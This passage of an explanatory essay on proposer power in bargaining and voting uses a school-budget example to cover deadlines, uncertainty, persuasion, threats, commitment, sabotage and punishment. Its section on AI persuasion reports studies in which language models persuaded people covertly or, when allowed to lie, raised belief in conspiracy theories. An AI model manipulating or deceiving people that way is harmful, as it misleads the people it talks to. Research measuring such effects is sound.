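When voters are dividing money and an offer needs *q* of *n* votes, the proposer can take everything in *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. Each round, it needs only *q* votes, so it can take everything from the other *n* − *q* voters. With three voters and two votes needed, it takes from one voter at a time and needs three rounds. In a chamber of 100 where 60 votes are needed, it can take from 40 members at a time and also needs three rounds. Three rounds are enough for any requirement up to two-thirds. If 90 of 100 votes are needed, the proposer needs 10 rounds, and under unanimity it can't take everything in any number of rounds.

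Ali and colleagues extend the result to all voting rules that they call "veto-proof", meaning that no single voter can block a proposal because some group of the others can pass it. Under these rules, the proposer needs at most as many rounds as there are voters. The result would not apply if Faye had a veto, since she could refuse every offer and keep her $2.

Decisions on a single line, such as the size of a budget, are usually not manipulable. If an outcome lies between the median voter's ideal and the proposer's, a majority will oppose any change the proposer prefers. Extra rounds therefore don't help the superintendent get more than $60 million.

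With three or more separate issues, the problem is almost always manipulable, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the proposer wants something very different. The proposer can find a small trade across the issues that pleases a majority and leaves it almost as well off, then add a small step toward its own ideal. Proposers therefore have a reason to bundle decisions. For example, a superintendent who decides how much each neighborhood's schools receive, as well as proposing the total budget, has many issues to trade across instead of one.

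### What a deadline does

The two theories disagree mainly because of the known last round. Ali and colleagues show this by removing the deadline from the four-plan example, after which the proposer gets Y instead of W. A majority that already has Y will not accept X, because the proposer would then move from X to W, and a majority prefers Y to W.

With a deadline, the proposer can offer X in the last round, and a majority would accept it because they can trust that the proposer has no time left to go further. Knowing this, voters 1 and 3 agree earlier to a path that leads to W, which they prefer to X. The proposer benefits from being unable to reopen the final decision, much as Diermeier and Fong's proposer would benefit from a promise not to reopen anything.

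In general, unless the number of rounds makes no difference, the proposer does best with several rounds and a known deadline, and worst with no deadline. Ali and colleagues infer that a proposer without a natural deadline has a reason to create one, for instance by declaring a crisis or tying the matter to a date by which the government must raise its debt limit. The deadline need not be known from the start. When money is divided by majority rule, it is enough for voters to learn of the deadline three rounds ahead.

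The theory with a deadline better fits a budget for a particular fiscal year, and the theory without one better fits a pension law that stays in force until someone changes it. Neither describes Congress very closely. Ali and colleagues cite findings that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence, but such influence falls far short of dictating the outcome. Members can also often make their own proposals, which both models rule out.

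### Divided and united responders

In the examples with a single responder, the proposer could dictate the outcome only when the responder disliked the fallback enough. Dora, Emil and Faye start with the entire $10, the best possible fallback for them as a group, and they still lose everything. Each of them is weak because of what the other two will agree to.

A single responder who held the whole $10 would refuse every offer, and the proposer would get nothing, however many rounds there were. The three voters could achieve the same result if they could bind themselves to vote as a bloc against any offer that took money from one of them. An ordinary promise would not be enough, because in the last round the proposer could offer Emil and Faye an extra dollar each out of Dora's money, and both would gain by breaking their word. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voting blocs would weaken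 the proposer.

A unanimity rule would protect all three without a pact, but it would also let any one of them block a change the other two badly needed. The school council's strength depends partly on the assumption that it votes as one. If its members cared mainly about their own neighborhoods, a superintendent who could move money between schools might get much more from them, even if they all liked the fallback.

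### When power may change hands

A proposer who expects to lose power, or to face a different responder, may ask for less than it could get. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, studied two rounds of proposals separated by an election that can replace the proposer, the responder or both. The policy in force after the first round becomes the fallback in the second.

Suppose the superintendent could raise the budget from $20 million to $60 million this year, but expects a more generous council next year, whose ideal budget is $55 million. If the budget is already $60 million, the new council will refuse any increase. If it is only $40 million, the new council will accept up to $70 million, which is the superintendent's ideal. The superintendent therefore gains by asking for only $40 million this year if next year's budget will stay in force long enough, say three years.

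Fear of losing power can have the same effect. Suppose the election instead brings in a superintendent who wants to spend nothing and a council that wants to spend $30 million. That council would accept a cut to zero if the fallback were $60 million, but would refuse anything below $20 million if the fallback were $40 million. A larger increase this year would therefore lead to a deeper cut next year.

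The advice reverses if the next superintendent and council are likely to want opposite changes. Neither will accept what the other wants, so this year's budget will last, and the superintendent should get as much as possible now. All this assumes the current council thinks only about this year's budget. Buisseret and Bernhardt show that a council that looks ahead may refuse some offers it would otherwise accept, and accept some it would otherwise refuse.

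Their model predicts that governments will make their boldest proposals early in a term, when no one will have a chance to revise them for a long time. In the American Congress from 1974 to 2013, members introduced about 35 percent of bills in the first four months of each two-year session and almost 70 percent in the first year. But bills take time to pass and new members arrive with plans, so we would expect a similar pattern even if the model were wrong.

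Buisseret and Bernhardt also give historical examples. In 1867 a British Conservative government extended the vote to part of the working class, and one historian they cite thought this had postponed further reform for nearly 20 years. In 1969 left-wing Labour members who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat their own government's plan to reform it, because they feared a reformed chamber would last longer. Forty years later, an American environmental group opposed a climate bill partly because the public might think the problem was solved. The Labour rebels and the environmental group did not control the proposals they opposed, so their cases show that people consider how a partial reform might affect later change, but not that proposers hold back because of it.

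## What changes when the two sides know different things

In the school-budget example, the superintendent knows which budgets the council will accept, and the council knows what each budget will buy. Real bargainers often lack one or both kinds of knowledge. A proposer who is unsure what the responder will accept usually gets less. A responder who can't judge the offer may refuse good proposals or accept bad ones, depending largely on how bad the fallback is.

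### A proposer who has to guess

Cameron and McCarty use an example to explain why refusals happen. In a version scaled up to a school budget, the fallback is zero and the superintendent wants $100 million. The council's ideal is $60 million if it is moderate and $25 million if it is tough. (The original figures are 0, 1, 0.6 and 1/4.) The council knows which type it is, but the superintendent doesn't.

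A tough council will accept up to $50 million and a moderate one up to $120 million. The superintendent therefore has two sensible offers. The safe offer, $50 million, will pass either way. The bold offer, $100 million, will pass only if the council is moderate, and otherwise the schools get nothing. If the superintendent cares only about the average result, the bold offer is better when

probability that the council is tough < (bold offer − safe offer) / (bold offer − fallback)

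Here the right-hand side is 50/100, or one half. If the fallback were $10 million, the safe offer would be $40 million and the right-hand side would be 60/90, or two-thirds. A better fallback makes the superintendent more willing to gamble because there is less to lose from a refusal. Romer and Rosenthal found the same for school boards that couldn't predict turnout.

This explains refusals without assuming that anyone has made a mistake. A superintendent who sees a 30 percent chance of a tough council should ask for $100 million, and the council will refuse three times in ten. The schools then get nothing, although both sides would have preferred $30 million to nothing. Refusals are more likely when the two sides want very different things. If the superintendent wanted only $45 million, either kind of council would accept it.

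The superintendent's doubt helps the moderate council. A superintendent who knew the council was moderate would take $100 million, $40 million more than the council wants. One who thinks the council is probably tough asks for $50 million, only $10 million less than the moderate council wants. The tough council gains nothing from the doubt, since $50 million is as far from its ideal as zero is.

### Why an empty threat can work

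A moderate council has a reason to threaten a refusal, because it wants the superintendent to think it is tough. But threats are easy to make, so it isn't obvious why the superintendent should believe one. Steven Matthews gave an answer in 1989, and Cameron and McCarty explain it using several types of president.

Suppose the council could also be accommodating, with an ideal of $90 million. The superintendent thinks there is a 40 percent chance the council is tough, a 20 percent chance it is moderate and a 40 percent chance it is accommodating. If the council says nothing, the superintendent asks for $100 million, because the chance of a tough council is below 50 percent.

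Now suppose the council speaks first. An accommodating council prefers $100 million to $50 million, so it says it would welcome a large budget, and gets one. The other two types threaten to refuse a large budget. Two-thirds of the councils that make this threat are tough, so the superintendent backs down and offers $50 million.

The threat is believable because an accommodating council doesn't want to make it. The moderate council is bluffing, since it would have accepted $100 million. The superintendent can't tell it from a tough council, because a moderate council that wants a lower offer would repeat anything a tough one said. The superintendent still gains from listening, because fewer offers fail and the average budget is $70 million, compared with $60 million if the council stays silent. If accommodating councils didn't exist, every council would make the threat and the superintendent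 would learn nothing from it.

Cameron tested Matthews's predictions on veto threats by presidents from Truman to Clinton and found strong support. Evans and Ng also found support in the Clinton and George W. Bush years, but saw signs that Congress sometimes wants a veto. In this "blame game", voters are the ones who are uncertain about the president, and Congress deliberately passes a bill that the president is bound to veto, which can make the president look extreme to them.

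Newspaper coverage gives some support to the blame-game explanation. If vetoes happened because Congress had misjudged the president, they should have come as a surprise, but Gilmour found that the press had predicted most of them. This is evidence against misjudgment as the cause of most American vetoes, although a public threat would also make a veto easier for journalists to predict.

### Refusing a good offer to look tougher

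Primo showed that a single responder gains nothing from the chance of a later offer when both sides know everything. Uncertainty changes this because the proposer can learn from a refusal.

Suppose the superintendent can ask for $100 million and, after a refusal, come back with $50 million. A moderate council might refuse the first offer to get the second, but talks could break down before the second offer and leave the schools with nothing. Accepting $100 million puts the council $40 million from its ideal. Refusing puts it $10 million away if the second offer comes and $60 million away if it doesn't. On average, refusing leaves the council closer to its ideal if the chance of a breakdown is below 60 percent.

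If the risk of breakdown is higher than that, a moderate council accepts at once. Only a tough council refuses, so after a refusal the superintendent knows to come down to $50 million. The possibility of a second offer also makes the superintendent more willing to open with $100 million. With a 60 percent risk of breakdown, doing so is worthwhile as long as the chance of a tough council is no more than 62.5 percent, compared with 50 percent when there is only one offer.

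When breakdown is less likely, some responders will refuse offers that they prefer to the fallback. Cameron's model, which allows for many types of president rather than two, predicts that Congress will make concessions after a veto. It also predicts more vetoes of important bills, which are likely to come back, but fewer at the end of a session, when a veto can no longer influence a later offer. Cameron and McCarty report substantial support for the model in American data since the Second World War.

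Refusing a proposal in order to look tough helps only if the proposer then asks for less. Most of the Oregon boards that lost a first vote in 1971 did not, so voters there would have gained little from this tactic.

A president who will deal with Congress for years may also veto an early bill to seem tougher in bargaining over later ones. McCarty's 1997 model predicts that Congress will therefore make generous offers early in a presidency and harsher ones later, a "honeymoon" effect. He found that presidents' support in Congress declined over time when the other party controlled it, but not when their own party did. This fits the model, in which a tough reputation is worth little to a president who mostly agrees with Congress. A general loss of popularity would presumably have reduced support whichever party controlled Congress.

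### Voters who cannot see the proposal

Voters often know what they have now but not what a ballot measure would do. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, modeled such voters facing a fully informed proposer. The proposer asks for its own ideal, even if voters would reject it if they knew what it would do, because a more modest proposal would look the same to them and win no more votes.

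The voters can still refuse, but they have to compare the fallback with what they expect such a proposer to want. The worse the fallback, the more likely they are to approve the proposal, regardless of what it contains. Jeffrey Banks had studied the opposite case, in which voters see the proposal but not the fallback. The Oregon voters who overlooked state aid were closer to that position.

Simple clues can restore some of the voters' protection. If putting a measure on the ballot is expensive, anyone who pays must want a substantial change, so voters who are happy with the fallback should vote no. Lupia tested this in laboratory elections. When voters were given no clues, the option that a fully informed majority would have preferred won 55 percent of the time. It won 86 percent of the time when voters knew that the proposer had paid to hold the election, and 92.5 percent when they knew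 everything.

Endorsements can help voters in the same way. In an exit poll on California's 1988 insurance measures, Lupia found that some voters knew which groups backed each measure but couldn't answer questions about the details. They voted much like similar people who could answer them.

### The cherry-picking trap

In many decisions, the proposer can't tell whether the responder has the expertise to judge an offer. *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, a November 2026 paper by Ali and colleagues, shows that the two sides can then fail to agree even when their interests mostly coincide.

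In the paper's example, the proposer privately sees a set of options and offers one to the responder. Each option has a number *x*. Compared with the fallback, the proposer gains *x* and the responder gains 2 − *x*, so options with *x* below 2 benefit both sides and those with *x* above 2 benefit only the proposer. The numbers are random, with small ones more common than large ones and an average of 1. About 86 percent of options would benefit both sides, and a randomly chosen option would give the responder an average gain of 1.

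But if the responder can never judge an offer, the proposer picks the option with the largest *x* rather than one at random. With three options, the largest *x* averages 1.83, which leaves the responder slightly better off than the fallback, so it accepts blindly. With four, the largest *x* averages 2.08, so the responder refuses every offer.

Now suppose the proposer has eight options and the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the offer. An informed responder accepts anything below 2 and refuses anything above it. The proposer has to choose between its favorite option overall and its favorite among those that benefit both sides.

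Suppose the proposer gets 2.6 from an offer that harms the responder and 1.8 from one that benefits both sides. If an uninformed responder always accepted, the proposer could get 2.6 three times out of four by making harmful offers, an average of 1.95, which is better than a certain 1.8. Proposers would make harmful offers so often that accepting blindly would be a mistake. If an uninformed responder always refused, a harmful offer would never pass, so the proposer would offer only options that benefit both sides, and accepting blindly would be safe.

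In the only stable outcome, the uninformed responder accepts some proposals, in this case about 17 percent. At that rate, the proposer makes an offer that harms the responder only if it is worth at least about three times as much to the proposer as the best option that benefits both. About 84 percent of proposals then benefit both sides. The informed responder accepts these whenever it receives them, and those acceptances make up 21 percent of all proposals. The uninformed responder's acceptances add another 13 percent, so only 34 percent of proposals pass.

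The responder can reasonably refuse most offers even though 84 percent of them are good, because the good ones help it only slightly and the harmful ones hurt it much more. The gains are small because the proposer picks the offer that leaves the responder the least. Since the uninformed responder is indifferent between accepting and refusing, the average loss from a harmful offer must be about five times the average gain from a good one.

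The proposer suffers from this distrust as well. The table shows each side's average gain over the fallback under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Proposer's gain | Responder's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer picks freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Proposer is bound to offer an option that benefits both, if one exists | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| A random draw picks the offer | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The proposer would gain about 55 percent by leaving the choice to a random draw. An ordinary promise to pick fairly wouldn't work, because the proposer would be tempted to break it once the responder trusted it.

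Having more options makes the problem worse. As their number grows, the proposer almost always offers something that benefits both sides, but the share of proposals that pass falls toward 25 percent, and in effect only informed responders accept. The proposer can then nearly always find an option just below 2, which gives the responder almost nothing in return for the risk. In a version where the proposer searches for options over time, one doubling of the search speed cut the proposer's gain by 44 percent and the responder's by 35 percent.

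Informing the responder helps both sides, up to a point. Ali and colleagues show that the benefit comes from more offers passing, whether harmful or not, while the proposer makes harmful offers as often as before. Once the responder is informed often enough to accept every offer it can't judge, informing it more often helps only the responder. Making the proposer offer a menu of options can also help, but sometimes backfires.

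Ali and colleagues cite the United States Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 as an example. Senators complained that Woodrow Wilson had negotiated it without them and suspected that its mutual-defense clause was a way to take power from Congress. The model may describe part of their reasoning, but many also disliked what the treaty plainly said.

In all these cases, the responder can be suspicious because the fallback is tolerable. If the fallback were one unit worse, a responder who can never judge an offer would accept blindly when there are up to ten options, rather than up to three. Ignorance can therefore reduce or increase the proposer's power. It leads to refusals that hurt both sides when the fallback is mild, but when the fallback is bad, it lets the proposer choose whatever it likes best, even if an informed responder would have refused.

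### A proposer who controls what the responder learns

A proposer can also try to change the responder's mind. For example, an interest group that drafts a bill may pay for a study of the bill's effects. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) examines how much such a proposer should reveal when the responder doesn't know its own ideal point.

In the main example, the fallback is 0 and the proposer wants 1. Suppose the responder's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Its expected ideal is then 0, so without further information it refuses any increase. If the responder learned its exact ideal from a study, the proposer's best offer would be 2/3, which would have a one-in-three chance of passing because the ideal would have to be at least 1/3.

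The proposer does better with a study that reveals only whether the responder's ideal is above or below −1/3. Two-thirds of the time, it is above. The responder then knows only that its ideal is between −1/3 and 1, with an average of 1/3, and will accept an offer of 2/3. This is the same offer as under full disclosure, but it passes twice as often. Half of the responders who accept it have ideals below 1/3 and would have refused if they had known.

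The study contains no lies, and the responder draws the correct conclusion from it. But the proposer gets all of the benefit, because a responder who hears "above" is indifferent between the offer and the fallback.

Partial disclosure helps the proposer when the two sides seem far apart. If the responder's ideal instead lay somewhere between −0.2 and 1, its expected ideal would be 0.4, and the proposer could get 0.8 by saying nothing. The proposer would then risk losing more from a study that revealed bad news than it could gain from one that revealed good news. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier models underestimated the proposer's power because they left out persuasion.

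All this requires the proposer to commit to the study in advance and report the result truthfully. If the proposer knew the answer and could say anything, it would always claim the responder's ideal was high, and the responder would learn nothing. A veto threat avoids this problem because some responders don't want to make one.

### How persuasive AI is

Recent experiments with AI give some idea of how far a proposer could move people by talking to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved people's views on British policy issues 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI,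 compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could deliver. When it could only send messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants could also donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

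Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading would protect voters who had time to reconsider, but a proposer who spoke to voters shortly before a take-it-or-leave-it vote wouldn't need the effect to last.

Covert persuasion was much weaker than open persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 people (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Because people can usually decline such an open conversation, the researchers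 concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the strong effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. This may be partly because a campaign has to find people willing to talk and then compete with everyone else who wants their attention. More people might be willing to listen to a proposer when the vote on the proposal concerns them directly, though none of these experiments tested that.

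AI persuasion also differs from the honest study in Kim and colleagues' model because it doesn't depend on the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people largely couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both were about equally persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in a theory substantially, as well as lower it. Instructing a model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theories.

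Even modest persuasion could be valuable to a sole proposer, because the most a council will accept rises twice as fast as its ideal budget. A proposer could also persuade people that the fallback is worse than it is, which would have the same effect on their votes as making it worse. The experiments measured agreement with policies rather than ideal points or beliefs about a fallback, so we can't infer from them how large either gain would be.

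## When the proposer can also make the fallback worse

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law sets the fallback and the proposer cannot change it. A proposer who could also lower the fallback might get more, but the responder would have to judge whether the proposer would actually lower it.

### Lapses and threats

Suppose the schools' money runs out on June 30, and they close if the council hasn't passed a budget by then. This is a lapse, a bad fallback that takes effect automatically. The superintendent may dread the closure more than the council does, but doesn't have to do anything to bring it about, so the council has no reason to wonder whether the superintendent is bluffing. Oregon's school closures before 1987 were lapses.

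Now suppose that the council's ideal budget, $40 million, continues unless someone changes it. The superintendent demands $70 million and warns that the schools will stay shut if the council refuses. This is a threat, because the superintendent would have to keep the schools shut after a refusal. By then the demand would have failed, and the closure would hurt the superintendent too, so the council may not believe the warning.

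An Alignment Forum post, *extortion and trade negotiations*, gives similar conditions for a threat. Giving in must leave the victim worse off than if the other side had done nothing, and carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than dropping the matter. An offer that a council accepts to avoid a lapse doesn't meet the first condition, because the council is no worse off than if the superintendent had offered nothing.

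If voters might not believe a threat to make the fallback worse, the proposer can sometimes do the damage first. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, cites Arthur Smithies's term "coercive deficiency" for deliberately spending a year's budget so early that the need for more money becomes irresistible. The highway department in the old-bridge example could similarly neglect repairs, so that the bridge was already in terrible shape by the time of the vote. The department would then have no threat left to carry out, but if the voters still refused, it would be left with a bridge in that condition.

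### How likely the harm has to be

With the budget at $40 million, the council would normally refuse any change. Agreeing to $70 million would put it 30 away from its ideal. Suppose that refusing leads the superintendent to inflict a harm *D* with probability *r*, where *D* is on the same scale as the council's distance from its ideal. If the council cares only about the average result, giving in pays when

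*rD* ≥ 30

| Harm to the council | Chance of harm at which giving in pays |
|---|---|
| 30 | Certain |
| 40 (schools closed all year) | Three in four |
| 60 | One in two |
| 300 | One in ten |

A harm below 30 can get the superintendent part of the $70 million, but never all of it. The council will accept at most $40 million plus *rD*, so an even chance of a year without schools would get the superintendent $60 million. When the harm is certain, this matches the formula for a fixed fallback. A certain harm of 30 is equivalent to a fallback of $10 million, the level at which the superintendent could get $70 million earlier.

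The table shows why someone might threaten a harm far greater than what is at stake. A threatened harm of 300 can work even if the council thinks the threat is probably empty. Schelling observed that a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, so a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. A superintendent who threatened to demolish every school might persuade the council less than one who threatened to close them for a month.

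### Would the superintendent do it?

At $40 million, the superintendent is 30 away from the ideal of $70 million. Carrying out the threat could therefore gain the superintendent at most 30, and only if it made the council give in. The superintendent would do it only if the resulting loss were smaller than that. If the council would hold firm anyway, carrying out the threat would gain nothing, and even a small loss would be a reason not to do it.

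Closing the schools for a year fails this test because it would leave the superintendent 70 away from the ideal instead of 30, a loss of 40. A council that knew this could safely refuse, even though the closure would hurt it as well.

The superintendent loses less from a shorter closure. If the school year has 40 weeks, the superintendent loses about 1 from closing for one week, which would be well worth accepting if it made the council give in. Schelling recommended dividing threats this way, and noted that landlords remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. But the council also loses only about 1 from a week's closure, so it may refuse in the hope that the superintendent will soon stop. The outcome then depends on which side can hold out longer.

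### Commitment

The superintendent could also try to make the closure unavoidable. Commitment means binding oneself now to an act that one might not choose later. Schelling's main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees this can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

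Commitment can turn an ordinary bargainer into a take-it-or-leave-it proposer. The buyer had no sole legal right to make an offer, but the bet had the same effect by making every other price unacceptable. This works only if the other side knows about the commitment and hasn't already made one of its own. If the seller has made a similar bet against accepting less than $19,000, the two are deadlocked.

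The bet also has a weakness because the seller can offer the third party, who gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, a small payment to cancel it. Schelling considered it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. They rely on devices that work only in some circumstances, such as staking their reputation in public or hiring an agent who gains from carrying out the threat and loses nothing by doing so. A superintendent, for example, might announce the closure so publicly that backing down would end their career.

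Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind themselves irrevocably, stake something they would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Some threateners, such as Hitler, really are irrational. A council facing such a person can't assume it is safe just because the losses from the closure would outweigh the gains.

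Committing to a threat is risky because the person making it may have misjudged the other side. Once the council has refused, both sides would be better off if the superintendent could escape the commitment. But the council would not have taken the commitment seriously if it were easy to escape.

### Nash's threat game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cases where the players choose threats and are bound by them. In this model, neither player has a monopoly on proposals. Each player first chooses what to do if they fail to agree, and the two choices together determine the fallback. They then settle on the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback.

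When they divide money that each values equally, this means each gets their fallback amount plus half of what remains. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $100 and get nothing if they disagree. Each then gets $50. If Ana can threaten an act that would cost her $10 and Ben $30, the fallback becomes a loss of $10 for her and $30 for him. Agreement is now worth $140 more than the fallback, so each gains $70 relative to their fallback. Ana gets $60 and Ben gets $40.

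Ben may have a threat too. Suppose carrying it out would cost him $5 and Ana $15. If both would carry out their threats when they fail to agree, the fallback is a loss of $25 for Ana and $35 for Ben, and they settle on $55 for Ana and $45 for Ben. A threat helps the person making it only if carrying it out would cost the other side more. If Ana's act would instead cost her $30 and Ben $10, and Ben made no threat, threatening it would reduce her share to $40.

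A committed take-it-or-leave-it proposer doesn't face this limit. Ben would accept any outcome that cost him no more than $30, so Ana could take the whole $100 plus $30 of his own money. The amount she could take would not depend on what it would cost her to carry out the threat, as long as Ben was sure she was bound to do it. A sole proposer takes all the gains from avoiding the threats, which Nash's players would share.

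The weak point of Nash's model is enforcing the threats. If talks fail, Ana would rather keep her $10 than spend it on hurting Ben. Abreu and Pearce (2015) note in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that this is much less of a problem when the two deal with each other repeatedly. They gave one reason in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (2007), which models bargaining between players who affect each other's earnings while they negotiate, with a small chance that either is stubborn.

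A calculating player then gains by imitating a stubborn one. The player can guarantee almost the share that Nash's theory assigns by demanding that share, refusing anything less and carrying out the threat in every period until the other side agrees. The threat now keeps up pressure during the talks, and stopping would reveal that the player isn't stubborn. The result requires enforceable agreements.

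### The American shutdown of 2025

The 2025 US government shutdown shows how hard it can be to gain from a fallback that hurts both sides. Funding for much of the government lapsed on October 1. Republicans controlled Congress, but a funding bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats could block it. Their main demand was an extension of tax credits that help people buy health insurance.

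The Democrats didn't need a credible threat to start the shutdown, because the money ran out by itself. But to continue it, they had to keep refusing while federal services got worse. The administration also fired federal workers during the shutdown, which made the fallback worse than the lapse alone. A small group of moderate Democrats eventually switched sides, and the Senate voted 60 to 40 to pass a bill reopening the government, as This Was News' *News on November 11, 2025* (2025) reports.

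The bill reversed the firings and ensured that federal workers would be paid. The Republicans had refused to negotiate directly over the credits but promised a Senate vote on them by mid-December. The shutdown ended on November 12, after 43 days. The promised vote then failed, 51 to 48 (Lou 2026, *$500,000 / SHUTDOWN*).

The Democrats therefore got a vote on the credits but not the credits. Reversing the firings only undid harm from the shutdown. Blocking the funding bill could put pressure on Republicans, but the Democrats couldn't pass the new law that the credits needed. This fits Nash's point that a bad fallback helps the side that minds it less. Some Democrats may also have wanted to draw voters' attention to health costs, and the bill's contents can't show whether they succeeded.

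The parties can also choose when funding will next lapse. In September 2026, Congress extended funding into December, which moved the next possible shutdown past the midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Congress passes funding bill to avoid October shutdown, pushing fight past midterms* (2026).

### Sabotage that pays for itself

A threat is easier to believe if carrying it out would serve some other purpose. An opposition party, for example, might sabotage a government's policy because it expects the failure to help it win the next election. In *A theory of policy sabotage*, Hirsch and Kastellec (2022) asked why this could work when voters can see the sabotage and know whom to blame. In their model, the saboteur can make a policy fail without effort but, other things being equal, prefers policies to succeed.

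Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter thinks the incumbent has a 40 percent chance of being competent and the challenger has a 50 percent chance. Policies succeed 80 percent of the time under a competent politician and 20 percent of the time under an incompetent one. Without sabotage, the incumbent's policy has a 44 percent chance of success. Success would raise the voter's estimate of the incumbent to 73 percent and secure reelection. If sabotage makes the policy fail, the voter learns nothing about the incumbent and the estimate stays at 40 percent, so the challenger is certain to win.

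If the incumbent started at 60 percent, the same sabotage would backfire. Without it, the policy would have a 44 percent chance of failing, and that failure would cost the incumbent the election. Sabotage gives the incumbent an excuse for the failure. It also achieves nothing against an incumbent so unpopular that even a success wouldn't secure reelection. The best target in this version is therefore a somewhat unpopular incumbent.

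The signals become more complicated if the saboteur knows how competent the incumbent is. Hirsch and Kastellec found that the saboteur interferes with a somewhat unpopular incumbent more often when the incumbent is competent. Sabotage therefore improves the incumbent's reputation, but the saboteur still interferes because a success would improve it more.

In *Dynamic Policy Sabotage* (Gieczewski and Li, 2020), sabotage takes effort and delays a policy's success without ruling it out. The main example is the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Republican officials in several states imposed burdensome licensing rules on the counselors who helped people enroll. Republicans also restricted federal money for a program that protected insurers against losses, and many insurers left the market.

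In their model, the opposition sabotages moderately popular policies more intensely as a fixed election date approaches. It doesn't sabotage very popular policies enacted late in the government's term, because voters will still support them at the election without having seen results. The government also gives up some policies because it expects sabotage. The opposition can therefore stop a policy without the votes to defeat it, and it doesn't need to commit to sabotage in advance, since everyone can see that sabotage would help it win.

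This is still closer to blocking power than to directive power. In both models, the saboteur wants to change who wins the election and never offers to stop in return for a concession. A saboteur who gained from the damage itself might find it hard to make such an offer credible, because the government would suspect the sabotage would continue after it conceded.

### Punishments that cost the proposer nothing

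A proposer who decides several matters can punish opponents without losing anything. Dahm and Glazer (2015) argue in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* that Romer and Rosenthal underestimated the proposer's power by leaving this out. In their model, a proposer can get every member of a legislature to vote for a policy that hurts them all, even though the fallback is harmless.

Suppose three legislators vote on one spending plan this year and another next year, and each plan needs two votes to pass. Each plan takes $1 from every legislator's district, and the proposer, who has no vote, decides who gets the $3. If a plan fails, nobody pays or receives anything. In the second year, the proposer gives $1 each to two legislators, who break even and vote yes, and keeps the last dollar. The third legislator loses $1.

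The proposer doesn't care which legislator is left out next year, so it can keep the entire $3 this year by announcing that anyone who votes no will be the first to be excluded. Suppose a legislator expects both colleagues to vote yes. The plan will pass either way, but voting no would give up a two-in-three chance of being included next year. All three therefore vote yes and expect to lose about $1.33 each over the two years, though they would have lost nothing if both plans had failed.

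The legislators can't easily escape the threat of being left out of next year's coalition by all voting no. If two of them vote no, the plan fails anyway, and the third can secure a place in that coalition by voting yes. The threat is credible without commitment because the proposer has to leave somebody out and loses nothing by choosing an opponent.

The proposer has to pay something if a legislator's vote could decide the outcome. If next year matters as much as this one, offering each legislator 50 cents this year makes voting yes worthwhile whatever the others do. The proposer then keeps $1.50 instead of $3. Dahm and Glazer show that these payments rise as a legislator's vote becomes more likely to decide the outcome, and suggest that proposers may therefore be more powerful in large legislatures.

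Even a small chance of exclusion can be enough to win a legislator's vote when that vote won't change the result. Dahm and Glazer use this to explain the reputation of Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911. Historians say he punished his opponents, but a study of his committee appointments found that he didn't do so consistently. Occasional punishment could have kept the others loyal.

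Dahm and Glazer also describe Senator James Buckley, who tried to remove 44 public works projects from a bill. The committee rejected all his amendments but cut the projects in his own state. Cases like these show that legislatures do punish people, but Dahm and Glazer had no data on how often members vote for something harmful because they fear punishment.

The argument requires that the proposer can leave an opponent out of next year's plan. If that plan needed all three votes, the proposer would have to satisfy everyone. A proposer with other favors to hand out, such as committee seats or campaign money, could still punish people under that rule. Schelling had described the same tactic between two bargainers, who may have no way to threaten each other until someone links two negotiations. In talks about tariffs on cheese and cars, for example, one country might threaten to raise a third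 tariff, but that threat is hard to make if the other country's negotiators are authorized to discuss only cheese and cars.

### The next demand

So far, the council has compared the harm with what it would lose by conceding once, but giving in may also show the superintendent that threats work. Schelling observed that a party that concedes moves toward its opponent's position and also changes how firm the opponent thinks it is.

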